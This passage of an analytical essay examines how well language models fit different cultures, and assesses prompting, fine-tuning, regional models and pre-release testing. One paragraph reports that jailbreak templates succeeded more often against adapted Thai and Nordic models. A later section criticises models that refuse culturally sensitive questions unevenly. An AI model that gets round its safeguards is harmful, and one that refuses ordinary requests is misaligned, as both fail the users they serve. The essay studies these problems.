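Cultural prompting cut the distance between GPT-4o's answers and Jordan's from 4.10 to 0.36, but for about 31 countries the distance stayed the same or grew. It rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland, from 0.59 to 2.72 for Luxembourg, from 0.21 to 2.26 for Andorra and from 0.45 to 2.48 for Switzerland. GPT-4o's default answers were already very close to Finland's, and the instruction to answer as a Finn moved them by at least 2.2 units. The model evidently represented Finns much less accurately when prompted to than it did by default. Those four countries had little room for improvement, but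 Taiwan's distance also rose, from 2.40 to 3.94, so a poor default fit doesn't guarantee that the prompt will help.

A developer could avoid some of these failures by testing the prompt for each country and using it only where it works, but this would still leave sizeable errors. GPT-4o's average remaining distance, 1.57, is about the same as the distance between its default position and Uruguay.

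In newer tests, naming the country in the prompt has worked less well for some uses. Wedgwood and colleagues found that it helped recent models with Kenya but hardly at all with Britain. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026) tried it in *Fluent but Foreign* on six general models and six trained for Indian users. On the cultural map, naming India moved the general models about 20% closer to India and the Indian ones only 6%. On multiple-choice questions about customs, the models scored an average of 16.1 points higher on American questions than on Indian ones. Naming India narrowed the gap to 14.4 points, but scores on both sets fell.

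Cultural prompts are also difficult to use in practice because people rarely tell a chatbot their nationality, as Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale point out in *Multilingual != Multicultural*. A company can name a country in the hidden instructions that precede every conversation, but then it is guessing the user's nationality.

A more compute-intensive method combines several cultural prompts. In *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) aimed for culturally neutral answers by having one model play Western, East Asian, African, Middle Eastern and South Asian personas. Each persona answered the question, read the other answers and revised its own, and then a final call to the model merged the results, for a total of 11 calls per question. With GPT-4o in English, eight judge models classified an average of 47.6% of direct answers and 57.6% of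 debated ones as having no cultural tendency.

The judges disagreed widely on what counts as neutral, with one rating 99% of the direct answers neutral and another 10%. The largest gain by far, from 60% to 93.9% neutral, came when GPT-4o judged its own output. Without that judge, the average gain falls from 10 points to about 6.6. Neutrality may also be the wrong goal. Debated answers about food mentioned mansaf and ugali as well as the usual dishes, but a balanced survey of the world's cooking may not be what someone in Nairobi wants when she asks what to make for dinner.

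### Asking in the local language

If people in Denmark wrote most of the Danish text in a model's training data, its answers to questions in Danish should reflect Danish opinion. However, much of the post-training that shapes an assistant's answers is in English, and its effects may carry over to every other language.

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale tested whether models that score better on language benchmarks also match real survey results more closely. They had three of Google's Gemma models and three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) write imaginary survey replies in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese, using prompts that didn't name a country. They measured the match by correlating the share of replies in favour of each topic with the real survey results.

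Gemma models that were more skilled in a language also matched local opinion better, in all four languages. With OpenAI's models, the relationship was positive only in English. It was too weak to distinguish from chance in Danish and Portuguese, and in Dutch the more skilled models matched local opinion worse. The researchers suggest that a model must be able to understand the question and follow the format before its answers can match anyone's opinions, but that better grammar adds little beyond that threshold. This seems plausible, but with only three models in each family, one unusual model could skew the result.

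When answering in Dutch, five of the six models were closer to American opinion than to local opinion, compared with three in Danish and none in Portuguese. Even the best correlations were about 0.4, while most national populations in the study correlate with one another at 0.7 to 0.95. Another country's survey would therefore usually have predicted Danish opinion better than a model answering in Danish.

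The consistency of a model's answers predicted fit much better than its language skill did. Part of that link comes from the measure itself, because answers that change each time a question is asked can't correlate closely with anything. Still, the link suggests that some apparent cultural distance is noise.

The results for Hindi are similar. When Agarwal and colleagues translated the cultural map's questions into Hindi, the Indian models moved 18% closer to India. They also moved closer to the United States, and the researchers attribute the apparent gain to this second shift. On opinion questions, scored from −1 (fully American) to +1 (fully Indian), translating both the questions and the instructions into Hindi shifted the Indian models by 0.06 on average.

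Prompting in Chinese has a stronger effect, at least on everyday subjects. Tan and Jiang's team asked open questions about food, festivals, manners, habits and customs in both languages, and found that prompting in Chinese replaced a Western slant with an East Asian one. They count this as a failure because they wanted neutral answers. A user in Chengdu might call it a success, though a Chinese speaker in Toronto or Kuala Lumpur might not.

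### What the July 2026 reports were about

In July 2026 the press reported that Claude is friendlier in some languages than in others. *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* (Tran, 2026), a summary of the story in *The Week*, claimed in a subheading that Claude in Arabic showed greater warmth than "other language models". The underlying study, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026), included no other company's models. It compared three versions of Claude across the 20 languages people use most on its website.

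The researchers sampled 309,815 conversations in which a user gave Claude a subjective task, such as commenting on a plan. Claude then labelled each conversation for the presence or absence of 339 values, including encouragement, accuracy and harm reduction. The researchers used a statistical method to reduce the labels to four axes, based on which values tended to appear together. They adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed, so the results shouldn't simply reflect Hindi speakers asking about different things.

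Replies in different languages differed most in their balance of warmth and rigour. Those in Hindi and Arabic were the warmest, with more humour, politeness and praise for the user's ideas, while those in English and Russian more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Claude was most deferential in Arabic, most cautious in English and readier to admit its own errors in Dutch. Two people who submit the same business plan, one in Hindi and the other in Russian, could therefore get different impressions of how good it is.

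The four axes account for only 15% of the variation in the labels, and Claude may detect warmth more readily in some languages than in others. Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences, though it suspects the amount and type of training text in each language, and it leaves open how much variation is desirable. The study is not evidence that writing in Hindi gets a user answers closer to Indian values, because nobody asked Hindi speakers whether they want more praise, and a warm reply can still give individualist advice.

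A smaller study suggests that switching languages may change little besides the tone. In *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, Baluta (2026) put 12 prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times in each of six European languages. The replies often followed a culturally neutral template with no local content. Fiction was an exception, as the Romanian stories used nature imagery typical of Romanian prose. Baluta wrote the prompts and was the only person to assess the replies.

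The same language can affect models differently, so a developer can't assume that Japanese prompts will bring out one set of Japanese values. In a simulated crisis from *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Claude Sonnet never launched nuclear weapons in French or Japanese when its side already dominated. In Japanese it often cited the victims as its reason, while in French it mostly argued that a strike would be excessive. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 13% of runs in Japanese, and otherwise reasoned that conventional forces were enough, without mentioning morality.

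### Training on survey answers

If prompts can't reach the right answers, a developer can try to train them in. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, did this in September 2026 with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes the model's large matrices of parameters and trains a small correction to some of them:

W′ = W + (a/r) · B · A

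Here W is a frozen matrix, a sets the strength of the correction, and B and A are thin matrices with a shared inner dimension r of 16. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers, but B and A together hold only 131,072. The whole procedure took less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

Czolgowski and Iyasele divided American, Slovak and Chinese survey respondents into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education. They asked each model to answer 100 times, as a member of each group, how important God is in their life on a scale from 1 to 10. Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, did worst with five American groups. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37% answered 10, while Bielik answered 5 about nine times in ten. The researchers then trained Bielik on 1,180 examples of how those five groups most often answered other questions,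 excluding any related to religion.

The gain carried over to the question about God, which the training had not included. Bielik's distance from the five groups fell by 16.8% on average, and all five improved. Its distance from Slovak groups also fell, by 10.4%, but its distance from Chinese groups rose by 50.2%. Training had apparently made Bielik rate God as more important whichever group it was simulating. This was a better match for Americans and Slovaks but badly wrong for China, where 52% of respondents answer 1. After training, the five groups Bielik matched worst were all older Chinese people. The average over the 58 groups outside the training set hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that average would have missed the damage.

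The method made Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese model, less accurate for the groups it already matched worst. Those groups were Chinese, and after training on their answers, the model's distance from them grew by 13.9% on average. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that the model was too small or that earlier preference tuning interfered. The training data may also be at fault. Each example pairs a question with the number of its most common answer, and survey scales differ in length and direction, so a model could learn which digits are common without learning what people believe. All of these results come from one question and three countries, with Slovakia substituted for Poland.

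Other evidence on whether gains carry over to new questions and tasks is mixed. In controlled experiments by Liu and colleagues, training on one group's opinions had a weaker effect on new questions than on those it covered. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe CultureLLM, for which Li and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each culture on survey answers and reworded versions of them. These models also improved at other tasks, such as detecting offensive language. Separate adapters would also have limited the harm in Bielik's case, because the system need not apply a correction for Americans to Chinese users, though it would still have to know the user's culture.

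The language of the training data may matter less than its content. Czolgowski and Iyasele also describe a study by Jinnai in which a model fine-tuned on English text reflecting Japanese moral norms did better than one fine-tuned on Japanese text reflecting Western norms.

### Preference data from more countries

Survey answers are short and reveal little about what makes a good reply. Preference data are closer to actual use, and two projects have collected them across countries. In one, PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with chatbots and rated the replies. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale consider it an important resource for modelling diverse preferences, but note that most of it is in English.

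Community Alignment, a dataset from Zhang, Milli and colleagues, contains nearly 200,000 comparisons of model replies by people in five countries. The researchers had found that people's preferences vary far more than models' replies, so they changed how the replies are produced as well as who chooses between them. They prompted the model to write replies that express different values. Otherwise, a model might write four secular replies to a grieving user, and a devout rater would have no way to show that she would have preferred a religious one.

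Broader data won't help much if the developer pools them in the usual way, because preference tuning magnifies whatever the majority of raters prefers. Slocum and colleagues propose a change to the objective itself, which they call Soft Preference Learning. The KL penalty in ordinary preference tuning consists of two parts:

D(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

H(π) is the entropy of the model's replies, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many of them. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives replies that the reference model would rarely give. Ordinary tuning uses one number, β, to set the weight of both. Soft Preference Learning gives variety a weight of its own, α, and maximises

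average reward + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

For two replies, where a share p of raters prefers y, the best policy is then

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α)

Setting α equal to β gives back the ordinary formula. With α = 1, the raters' shares keep their original proportions, while a small β prevents the reference model from outweighing them. Take the earlier example, in which 60% of raters prefer the reply that affirms a duty of care but the reference model gives it only a 10% chance:

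| Settings | How often the model affirms the duty |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning, α = β = 1 | 14% |
| Ordinary tuning, α = β = 0.1 | 86% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 0.2, β = 0.1 | 72% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 55% |

The last row comes close to the raters' 60%, while ordinary tuning produces figures far above and far below it. But Slocum and colleagues found that quality suffers when α is large, and that the method works best between ordinary tuning and proportional representation. At the middle setting of α = 0.2, a reply that 80% of raters prefer would still appear 99.9% of the time if the reference model had no preference. In practice, the method may therefore give minorities little more representation than ordinary tuning does.

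In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the new tuning method produced more varied text. Asked repeatedly for a story about a doctor, the ordinary model kept giving the doctor the same name, while the new one varied the name, the sex and the relative involved. Raising the temperature setting also increased variety but soon produced gibberish. In mathematics, ordinary tuning was better on easy and medium problems, and the new method was better on hard ones when the model had many attempts. The main experiments didn't compare the model's answers with those of a surveyed population, so the claim of fairer representation rests on the proof.

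### Models for one country or region

The most expensive remedy is to build or adapt a model for a particular population. The most detailed test of this is by Agarwal and colleagues, who compared six Indian models with six general ones on four tasks. The Indian models were Sarvam-M, Nanda, Krutrim-2, Airavata, Aryabhatta and Gajendra, which have 7 to 24 billion parameters. The general models were GPT-4o and members of the Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Aya families, and several of them were the starting point for an Indian model. The tasks covered the cultural map, survey opinion, knowledge of customs and the application of etiquette.

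When the prompt named no country, the United States was closer to India on the cultural map than any of the Indian models were. The average American's answers to the ten questions would therefore have approximated Indian values better than the answers of a model trained for Indians. Under some of the other prompts, Sarvam-M was closer to India than the United States was. Regional training doesn't explain this, because Mistral 3.1, the general model Sarvam-M was built on, was closer still.

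For survey opinion, the researchers chose 94 questions on which Indians and Americans differ. They subtracted each model's similarity to American answers from its similarity to Indian ones, then divided by the greatest difference that was possible:

lean = (Sim(model, India) − Sim(model, US)) / (1 − Sim(India, US))

Sim, the similarity score, is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. If a model scores 0.50 with India and 0.65 with the United States, and the two countries score 0.40 with each other, its lean is −0.15/0.60 = −0.25, or a quarter of the way from neutral to fully American. No model leaned significantly towards India. Sarvam-M leaned 22% towards the United States, more than Mistral 3.1 did. When asked about military rule, 53% of Indians called it somewhat or very good and 17% called it very bad, whereas Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%.

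Some of the smaller Indian models had a lean near zero, which could mean either that they balance the two countries or that they resemble neither. The second explanation is more likely for two of the six, Airavata and Gajendra, because they did little better than chance on etiquette in both countries.

The clearest evidence on regional training comes from comparing the Indian models with the general ones behind them. These are their scores on 46 Indian and 20 American questions from CulturalBench:

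| General model and its Indian version | Indian customs | American customs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

Only Aryabhatta gained on Indian customs. Some of these changes are tiny, since two percentage points is about one question in 46. The researchers call them significant, but that can only be because they asked every question 120 times and counted each answer separately. They also compared the Indian models with the assistant versions of the general models, so part of the loss may come from the Indian models' weaker training as assistants.

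The drop in etiquette is harder to dismiss. When the prompt gave only the country, Mistral 3.1 judged 61% of 29 Indian stories correctly and Sarvam-M 35%, hardly above chance. Of the two models, only Mistral 3.1 recognised the mistake in a story where Emily passes the salt with her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful.

Agarwal and colleagues blame the training data. Several Indian developers had machine-translated English instructions into Hindi, which teaches a model Hindi sentences about American life. They used comparatively little native material, such as 6,000 articles from the Hindi version of WikiHow. This explanation fits the results but remains a hypothesis. Krutrim-2, which an Indian company seems to have developed from the start of pretraining, also leaned towards the United States.

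### Indian writers with an Indian model

The same study tested whether any of this matters when people write with the models' help. It follows the earlier writing-suggestion experiment and uses the same four tasks. Of 115 Indian participants, 24 wrote unaided, 36 had suggestions from GPT-4o, 29 from Sarvam-M, and 26 from Sarvam-M after it was told it was helping an Indian user.

Texts written with Sarvam-M were slightly more similar to unaided Indian writing than texts written with GPT-4o (0.575 against 0.559, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.002 to 0.029). Giving Sarvam-M information about the user raised the similarity only to 0.578. The groups who wrote unaided and with GPT-4o are exactly the same size as the Indian groups in the earlier experiment. If they are the same people, the researchers didn't assign all four groups at random from one pool, and a difference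 this small could come from differences between the participants.

For foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian, and included pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. For festivals, it usually suggested Diwali first, whereas GPT-4o suggested Christmas. When one participant chose India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue. When the prompt said that the user was Indian, all of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were Indian, but it still described them in the style of a tourist brochure, with phrases like "spices that tell a story".

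### Regional models that did better

India may be an unfavourable case because its models were small and most were adapted from foreign models. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models in the languages of six countries, using questions from sources such as citizenship tests, school exams and civil service exams. For five of the languages, the table compares a home model with a foreign model of the same size class and with GPT-4o.

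| Exam | Home or regional model | Foreign model of the same class | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B: 85.3% | Mistral-123B: 67.9% | 81.7% |
| French | Mistral-123B: 95.2% | Qwen2-72B: 90.5% | 98.1% |
| Korean | HyperClovaX: 71.7% | Mistral-123B: 57.2% | 87.6% |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B: 45.8% | Llama3-8B: 47.1% | 72.7% |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3-8B: 61.4% | Llama3-8B: 62.4% | 95.0% |

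The first three home models, which large companies developed themselves, outscored the foreign one. The Thai and Nordic models are adaptations of Llama 3 and scored slightly below the original, much as the Indian ones did. Five languages are too few to be sure, but the pattern suggests that local data help more when they are part of a model's main training than when they are added at the end. Qwen2's win over GPT-4o warrants some caution because the Chinese questions come from C-Eval, a public test that Qwen's developers use to advertise their models.

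A citizenship test measures knowledge rather than values, so Chae and colleagues also asked 15 native speakers to rate the models' open-ended answers from 1 to 5. GPT-4o scored higher for sociocultural alignment, with 4.8 against HyperClovaX's 4.3 in Korean and 5.0 against Nordic-Llama3's 1.8 in Norwegian. HyperClovaX was better at continuing a Korean novel, scoring 4.7 against GPT-4o's 4.3. With so few raters for each language, one person's opinion could reverse a gap of that size. GPT-4o was also much larger than the adapted models, so these results can't show how a regional model as large as today's best would perform.

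Adapting a model can also weaken its safeguards. Researchers combined ten harmful requests with 75 templates people use to get around a model's restrictions. The attacks succeeded 15.6% of the time with Llama3-8B, and two to three times as often with its Thai and Nordic versions.

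## Does the argument for testing before deployment hold?

If prompts, local languages and regional training can't reliably correct a poor fit, developers could at least measure how poor it is before releasing a model. Several research groups call for this, with varying force. Shankar and colleagues want systematic evaluation of how models represent religious and cultural identities "before their widespread adoption". Agarwal and colleagues want cultural evaluation to be a first-class requirement alongside multilingual benchmarks. Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, also call for safety testing in the languages of the Global South. Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, go furthest and would make an audit of cultural validity a condition for approving a deployment.

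Put together, their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers release the same model to populations whose values, practices and knowledge differ.
2. The model fits some of these populations much worse than others.
3. A poor fit harms the people concerned.
4. Tests of capability, fluency and general safety do not reveal a poor fit.
5. Finding a poor fit before release is better than finding it afterwards.
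6. Developers should therefore measure the fit before they release a model to a population.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption about cost, namely that measuring is cheap compared with the harm it might prevent.

### How well the evidence supports the premises

Populations clearly differ, as the survey answers on caring for ageing parents show. The evidence that models fit some populations worse than others is good at the extremes, such as the United States and Egypt, but inconsistent for the countries in between and almost absent for most of sub-Saharan Africa.

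The claim about harm is much weaker. Experiments show that an assistant can make people's writing more generic, but the more serious harms that critics describe are still predictions. For now, the argument shows only that serious harm is plausible enough to be worth checking for.

The claim that ordinary tests miss the problem has better support. *CuBEs* tested 13 models for political bias without specifying a culture and mostly picked up the American divide between conservatives and progressives. When it set the same kind of test in non-Western cultures, it found bias on religious and colonial questions instead. *AdaCultureSafe* (2026) paired questions about a culture with requests that test whether a model treats it respectfully, and found that knowledge didn't predict respect. Banerjee and colleagues cite evidence that culturally harmful behaviour can persist even when a model's toxicity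 scores look acceptable.

General benchmarks can also seem more international than they are. Zahra and colleagues examined SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. It contains 128 questions about Colombia, but a single contributor wrote 117 of them, all asking when a municipality was founded. All other Global South countries together account for 5.4% of the questions. In a sample of 600 conversations from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, 76.3% of the prompts were in English, the language of an estimated 25.9% of internet users.

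Zahra and colleagues overstate one finding. They write that every SimpleQA question requires verification in English-language archives, but they scored each question 1 on this point, which their scale defines as "Primarily English; alternatives exist". General tests do offer some guidance on fit, because newer and more capable models have also moved closer to public opinion in several countries. But a good general score doesn't show which populations the model still serves badly.

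Nobody seems to have compared testing before release with testing after it, so the fifth premise rests on reasoning. A developer can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded, and other developers may train their models on its answers and pass on its biases. Later fixes may also not help the people who need them, since Banerjee and colleagues report that safety patches made in English often fail to carry over to languages with little training text. But real conversations reveal uses that no tester anticipated. These considerations favour testing both before and after release, but they don't show that testing before release would catch most of the problems.

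### Measuring, matching and withholding

People who call for cultural testing often combine three demands: that developers measure and publish how well a model matches the population, that they make it match, and that they withhold it if it scores too low. Each demand needs more evidence to justify it than the one before.

Measuring how closely a model's answers fit a population's, and publishing the results, is justified if fit varies between populations, ordinary tests miss this variation, and harm is plausible. People don't have to agree on how a model should answer, because the score only describes the distance between its answers and the population's. Testing can cost very little where good surveys exist. Shankar and colleagues paid translators a total of $125 to translate questions from three Pew surveys into about a dozen Asian languages. A new national survey costs far more, so testing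 is cheap only for countries that pollsters already cover.

Requiring a model to match a population is, in its strictest form, the distributional pluralism that *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) also describes. A developer who accepts this demand needs a reason to think the population's opinions are the right standard, a way to tell which population a user belongs to, and a training method that works. So far, the methods are unreliable. Training that brought one model closer to five American groups moved it 50% further from Chinese groups.

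Even a good method wouldn't settle what the standard should be. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) proposes adjusting models with personas built from World Values Survey data, but warns that "Alignment is not legitimacy". A close match with a survey doesn't show that the majority's preference should govern a decision.

Withholding a model requires evidence that the score can reliably separate good models from bad ones, and that people in countries where the model scores below the minimum are better off without it. If a regulator set the minimum Wasserstein score at 0.80, DeepSeek-R1 would be unavailable in Egypt and Myanmar, where it scored 0.786 and 0.788 in the worldwide comparison. Yet the uninformed model from the earlier example, which gives every answer about parental care 20%, would pass in Mongolia with a score of 0.86.

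### When the majority is wrong or oppressive

*Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) cites surveys in which majorities across much of the Middle East, North Africa and sub-Saharan Africa reject homosexuality, and reports that 67 countries criminalize consensual same-sex acts. Suppose nine in ten people in a country think homosexuality is wrong, and a frightened 17-year-old there asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to be gay. A model that matched the population would answer yes about nine times in ten.

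Kazeev and Phan give other examples, including acceptance of wife-beating and caste segregation. They conclude that a model cannot be neutral and must either enforce such norms where they are dominant or override them by design.

Some of the paper's figures are weaker evidence than they appear. It estimates that well over two billion adults live in countries where majorities reject homosexuality, but this total includes people who disagree with the majority. It also cites UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, while only about 30% of adults consider physical punishment necessary. A model matched to what parents do would give different advice from one matched to what adults believe. But one clear counterexample is enough to refute a general duty to match, and the 17-year-old's case is one. *Justice After Identity* (2026), an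 essay on alignment and justice, treats human preferences as evidence about how a model should behave but not as the final standard.

None of this counts against measuring alignment, and the 17-year-old's case even supports it. He is safer if the model's advice reflects the fact that his family, school and police may be hostile. Encouraging him to tell everyone could put him in danger, though the same advice might be fine in Amsterdam. A model can accurately describe what the people around him think without agreeing with them, and a good test would score accuracy and agreement separately.

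### Relativism, pluralism and human rights

If majority opinion can't be the standard, something else has to limit its influence. Kazeev and Phan propose fixed minimum standards of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and say models should adapt to local values within those limits. They call advice that ignores a culture's reliance on family in old age "incompetent, not principled". Even these critics of matching majority opinion would therefore want a model to take the duty to care for a parent seriously when a daughter in Lagos asks about her frail mother.

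Their floor doesn't protect everyone they want it to. Accuracy rules out telling the 17-year-old that he is ill, and evidence of harm counts against advising parents to hit their children. But someone can disapprove of gay couples, or of marriage between castes, without making a factual error, lying or breaking a law. Kazeev and Phan write that values such as gender roles have no external benchmark, so by their own criterion a model may apparently adapt to many such views. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) raises a further doubt about the floor. Everyone seems to want truthfulness, but people who ask for it have different ideas of what counts as knowledge.

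Human rights address the gap more directly. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, grants people rights because they are human, regardless of what others think of them. These include the right to take part in cultural life. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) used the declaration to test 11 models. GPT-4.1 wrote 144 scenarios in which a government limits one of 24 rights, either slightly or severely, in normal times, during civil unrest or after a natural disaster. The researchers presented these in eight languages, using machine translation, and had GPT-4.1 rate the models' written answers from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

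Most models accepted restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. The largest difference was for GPT-3.5, now a very old model, which averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. If many Indians favoured the restrictions, a test of fit with local opinion would count the higher Hindi score as an improvement, while a test based on rights would show that Hindi speakers were getting weaker support for the same freedoms.

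Rights conflict, so the Declaration can't serve as a simple answer key. Restricting travel during an epidemic limits freedom of movement to protect health, and many people would accept it. Samway and colleagues had only four people judge a sample of 20 scenarios for comparison, so we can't tell from the study how much support for restrictions would be reasonable.

A moral relativist, who holds that right and wrong depend on each society's standards, would object that human rights are just the values of one tradition. Surveys can't establish relativism as a basis for matching, because they show only that societies disagree, and some of those societies may be mistaken. If the majority's standards settle what is right, everyone who opposed slavery in a society that accepted it was wrong until they had persuaded most people. Relativism also doesn't make clear which society's standards apply to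 an Egyptian living in Berlin. And a relativist can't say that a Californian company is wrong everywhere to export Californian values, because that would be a universal rule.

Value pluralism is a better foundation. A pluralist holds that there are several real goods, such as loyalty to family and freedom to shape one's own life, and more than one reasonable way of ranking them, though none that permits persecuting a minority. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Pluralism Evaluation Framework* takes a similar position. It proposes testing whether a model can express a range of cultural perspectives when asked, and leaves developers and users to decide which ones a given product should express. It states explicitly that this is not moral relativism.

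### Nations, averages and stereotypes

Matching can go wrong even on harmless subjects, because a country is a crude stand-in for a culture. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment* lists groups that are not visible in national figures, including migrants, Indigenous peoples and religious minorities, and says its method must never be used to infer a person's values from their nationality. Bhattacharyya and colleagues worry that readers could turn findings about a group into rules for how its members behave or how an AI system should treat them.

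The Collective Intelligence Project illustrates the danger with an example in which a user hosting a dinner for Thai in-laws asks about a gift. The bad sample answer recommends handmade wood carvings and a series of gestures, and warns that Thai people "are very traditional" and will be offended by mistakes. The good one suggests fruit or sweets and tells the user to ask their spouse, because expectations differ by region and generation. A test that rewarded every mention of a Thai custom would probably score the bad answer higher.

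This is a serious problem for matching, which requires a model to guess who the user is and then treat that person as typical. A developer can measure alignment without making that guess, by reporting results for regions, religions and age groups beside the national figure and checking whether a model's answers vary as much as people's do. However, surveys often include too few members of a minority for a precise estimate.

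### Governments that define the values

Governments could use a requirement to respect local values to justify censorship, and some already test models in this way. In China, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a standard from the national cybersecurity committee, set pass marks for models. At least 90% of sampled answers had to be free of 31 listed risks, which include ethnic and gender discrimination but also content that harms the image of the state. A model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. According to Euronews (2024), officials tested answers about President Xi Jinping, and China's most popular chatbots began declining questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

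Russia is preparing something similar. Under a law in force since 1 September 2026, a model must be assessed for conformity with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" before it can gain "sovereign" or "national" status, which brings state support. *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) reports a plan to turn those values, already listed in a presidential decree, into a benchmark. Accredited laboratories would test the models and a ministry would make the final decision, but the government had not adopted the rules by early October. Meduza reported in *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026) that the bill parliament passed lists both human rights and traditional values among its principles.

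American companies face similar requests. Albergotti reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (2026) that OpenAI was working with the Abu Dhabi company G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates. One person on the project said the country hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its rules for how models should behave, does not let local adaptation override the more important rules "except as it relates to legal compliance", which is a large exception in a country whose laws restrict speech. OpenAI promises in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) to tell ChatGPT users when it has left something out for legal reasons, but this does not prevent the censorship.

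The best reply is that these governments measure obedience, not how well a model reflects the population's views. In survey comparisons, American models matched Chinese opinion about as well as Chinese models did. Yet The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* reports that when a Fudan University laboratory rated chatbots for "safety compliance", ByteDance's scored 66.4% and GPT-4o 7.1%. Surveys can also contradict official accounts of what a nation believes. For example, more Russians accept sex between unmarried adults than condemn it, so a benchmark that presented strict sexual morality as the Russian view would misrepresent them. People in authoritarian states may hide some opinions from interviewers, but independent surveys are still better evidence of what they think than a government decree.

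This reply defends publishing scores, which gives nobody the power to block a model, but it does not defend requiring a minimum score for release. If a regulator can block a model for failing to reflect local values, whoever defines those values controls what the model may say.

### Delay and unreliable scores

A threshold would also do the most harm to the people it was meant to help. Americans and Canadians would probably get a new model immediately, while Egyptians waited for the developer to improve it. People who had to wait would lose benefits such as the time Indian participants saved when they wrote with GPT-4o's suggestions. Some would turn to models that nobody had tested. Albergotti mentions this risk for censored chatbots, whose users may switch to open models that run on their own computers.

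The length of the delay is hard to estimate. The Decoder reports that an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told reporters that China's official tests took months of trial and error. But that company had to keep changing its model until it passed, so its experience is weak evidence of how long a test that only produces a score would take.

Measurement error is a bigger problem for a release threshold than for a published score, because a developer can publish a score with a range around it, but a release decision has to be yes or no. Suppose a test wrongly fails an adequate model one time in 20, and a developer must pass in 50 countries before releasing the model anywhere. If the errors are independent, the chance that an adequate model passes every test is 0.95^50, or about 8%. With separate decisions for each country, the model would still be kept out of two or three countries by chance,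 on average.

Supporters of a threshold can answer that releasing untested models can also cause harm. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes AI in the Global South as currently deployed without evaluation. That is a good reason to test, and perhaps to set a deadline for publishing the results, but it doesn't show that people should have to wait until a model passes.

### Whether a model can avoid taking sides

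Models that declined to take sides might seem to avoid all these difficulties. OpenAI expresses some sympathy for restraint. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that training models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

Researchers can test whether declining to answer is neutral by checking whether it affects all populations equally and whether the refusal itself contains a view. The evidence suggests that it is not neutral in either respect. In the tests described earlier for the Middle East and North Africa, models refused sensitive questions more often for Palestine than for any other country. The Collective Intelligence Project gives the example of a user who asks how to take khat, a leaf that people in Yemen, Ethiopia and Somalia chew on social occasions. The sample refusal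 describes khat as illegal and refers the user to an American helpline, which would not help someone in Sana'a.

Refusing to discuss a dispute can also favour one side. A chatbot that won't discuss the Tiananmen Square protests helps the government that suppressed them. A developer may not notice which disputes a model enters, since *CuBEs* found that political divisions differ between cultures. A model trained to be even-handed between American parties could still take a side on a colonial question.

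Declining to answer works better for some requests, such as whom to vote for, where users can easily find the relevant arguments and decide for themselves. For most contested questions, presenting several views is more useful, but the developer must choose which views to include. *Justice After Identity* warns that a single moderate answer can hide that people fall into separate groups with incompatible values. A developer who wants a neutral model therefore also has to test it, by comparing refusal rates across countries and languages and checking whose views appear in the answers.

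### The version of the argument that stands

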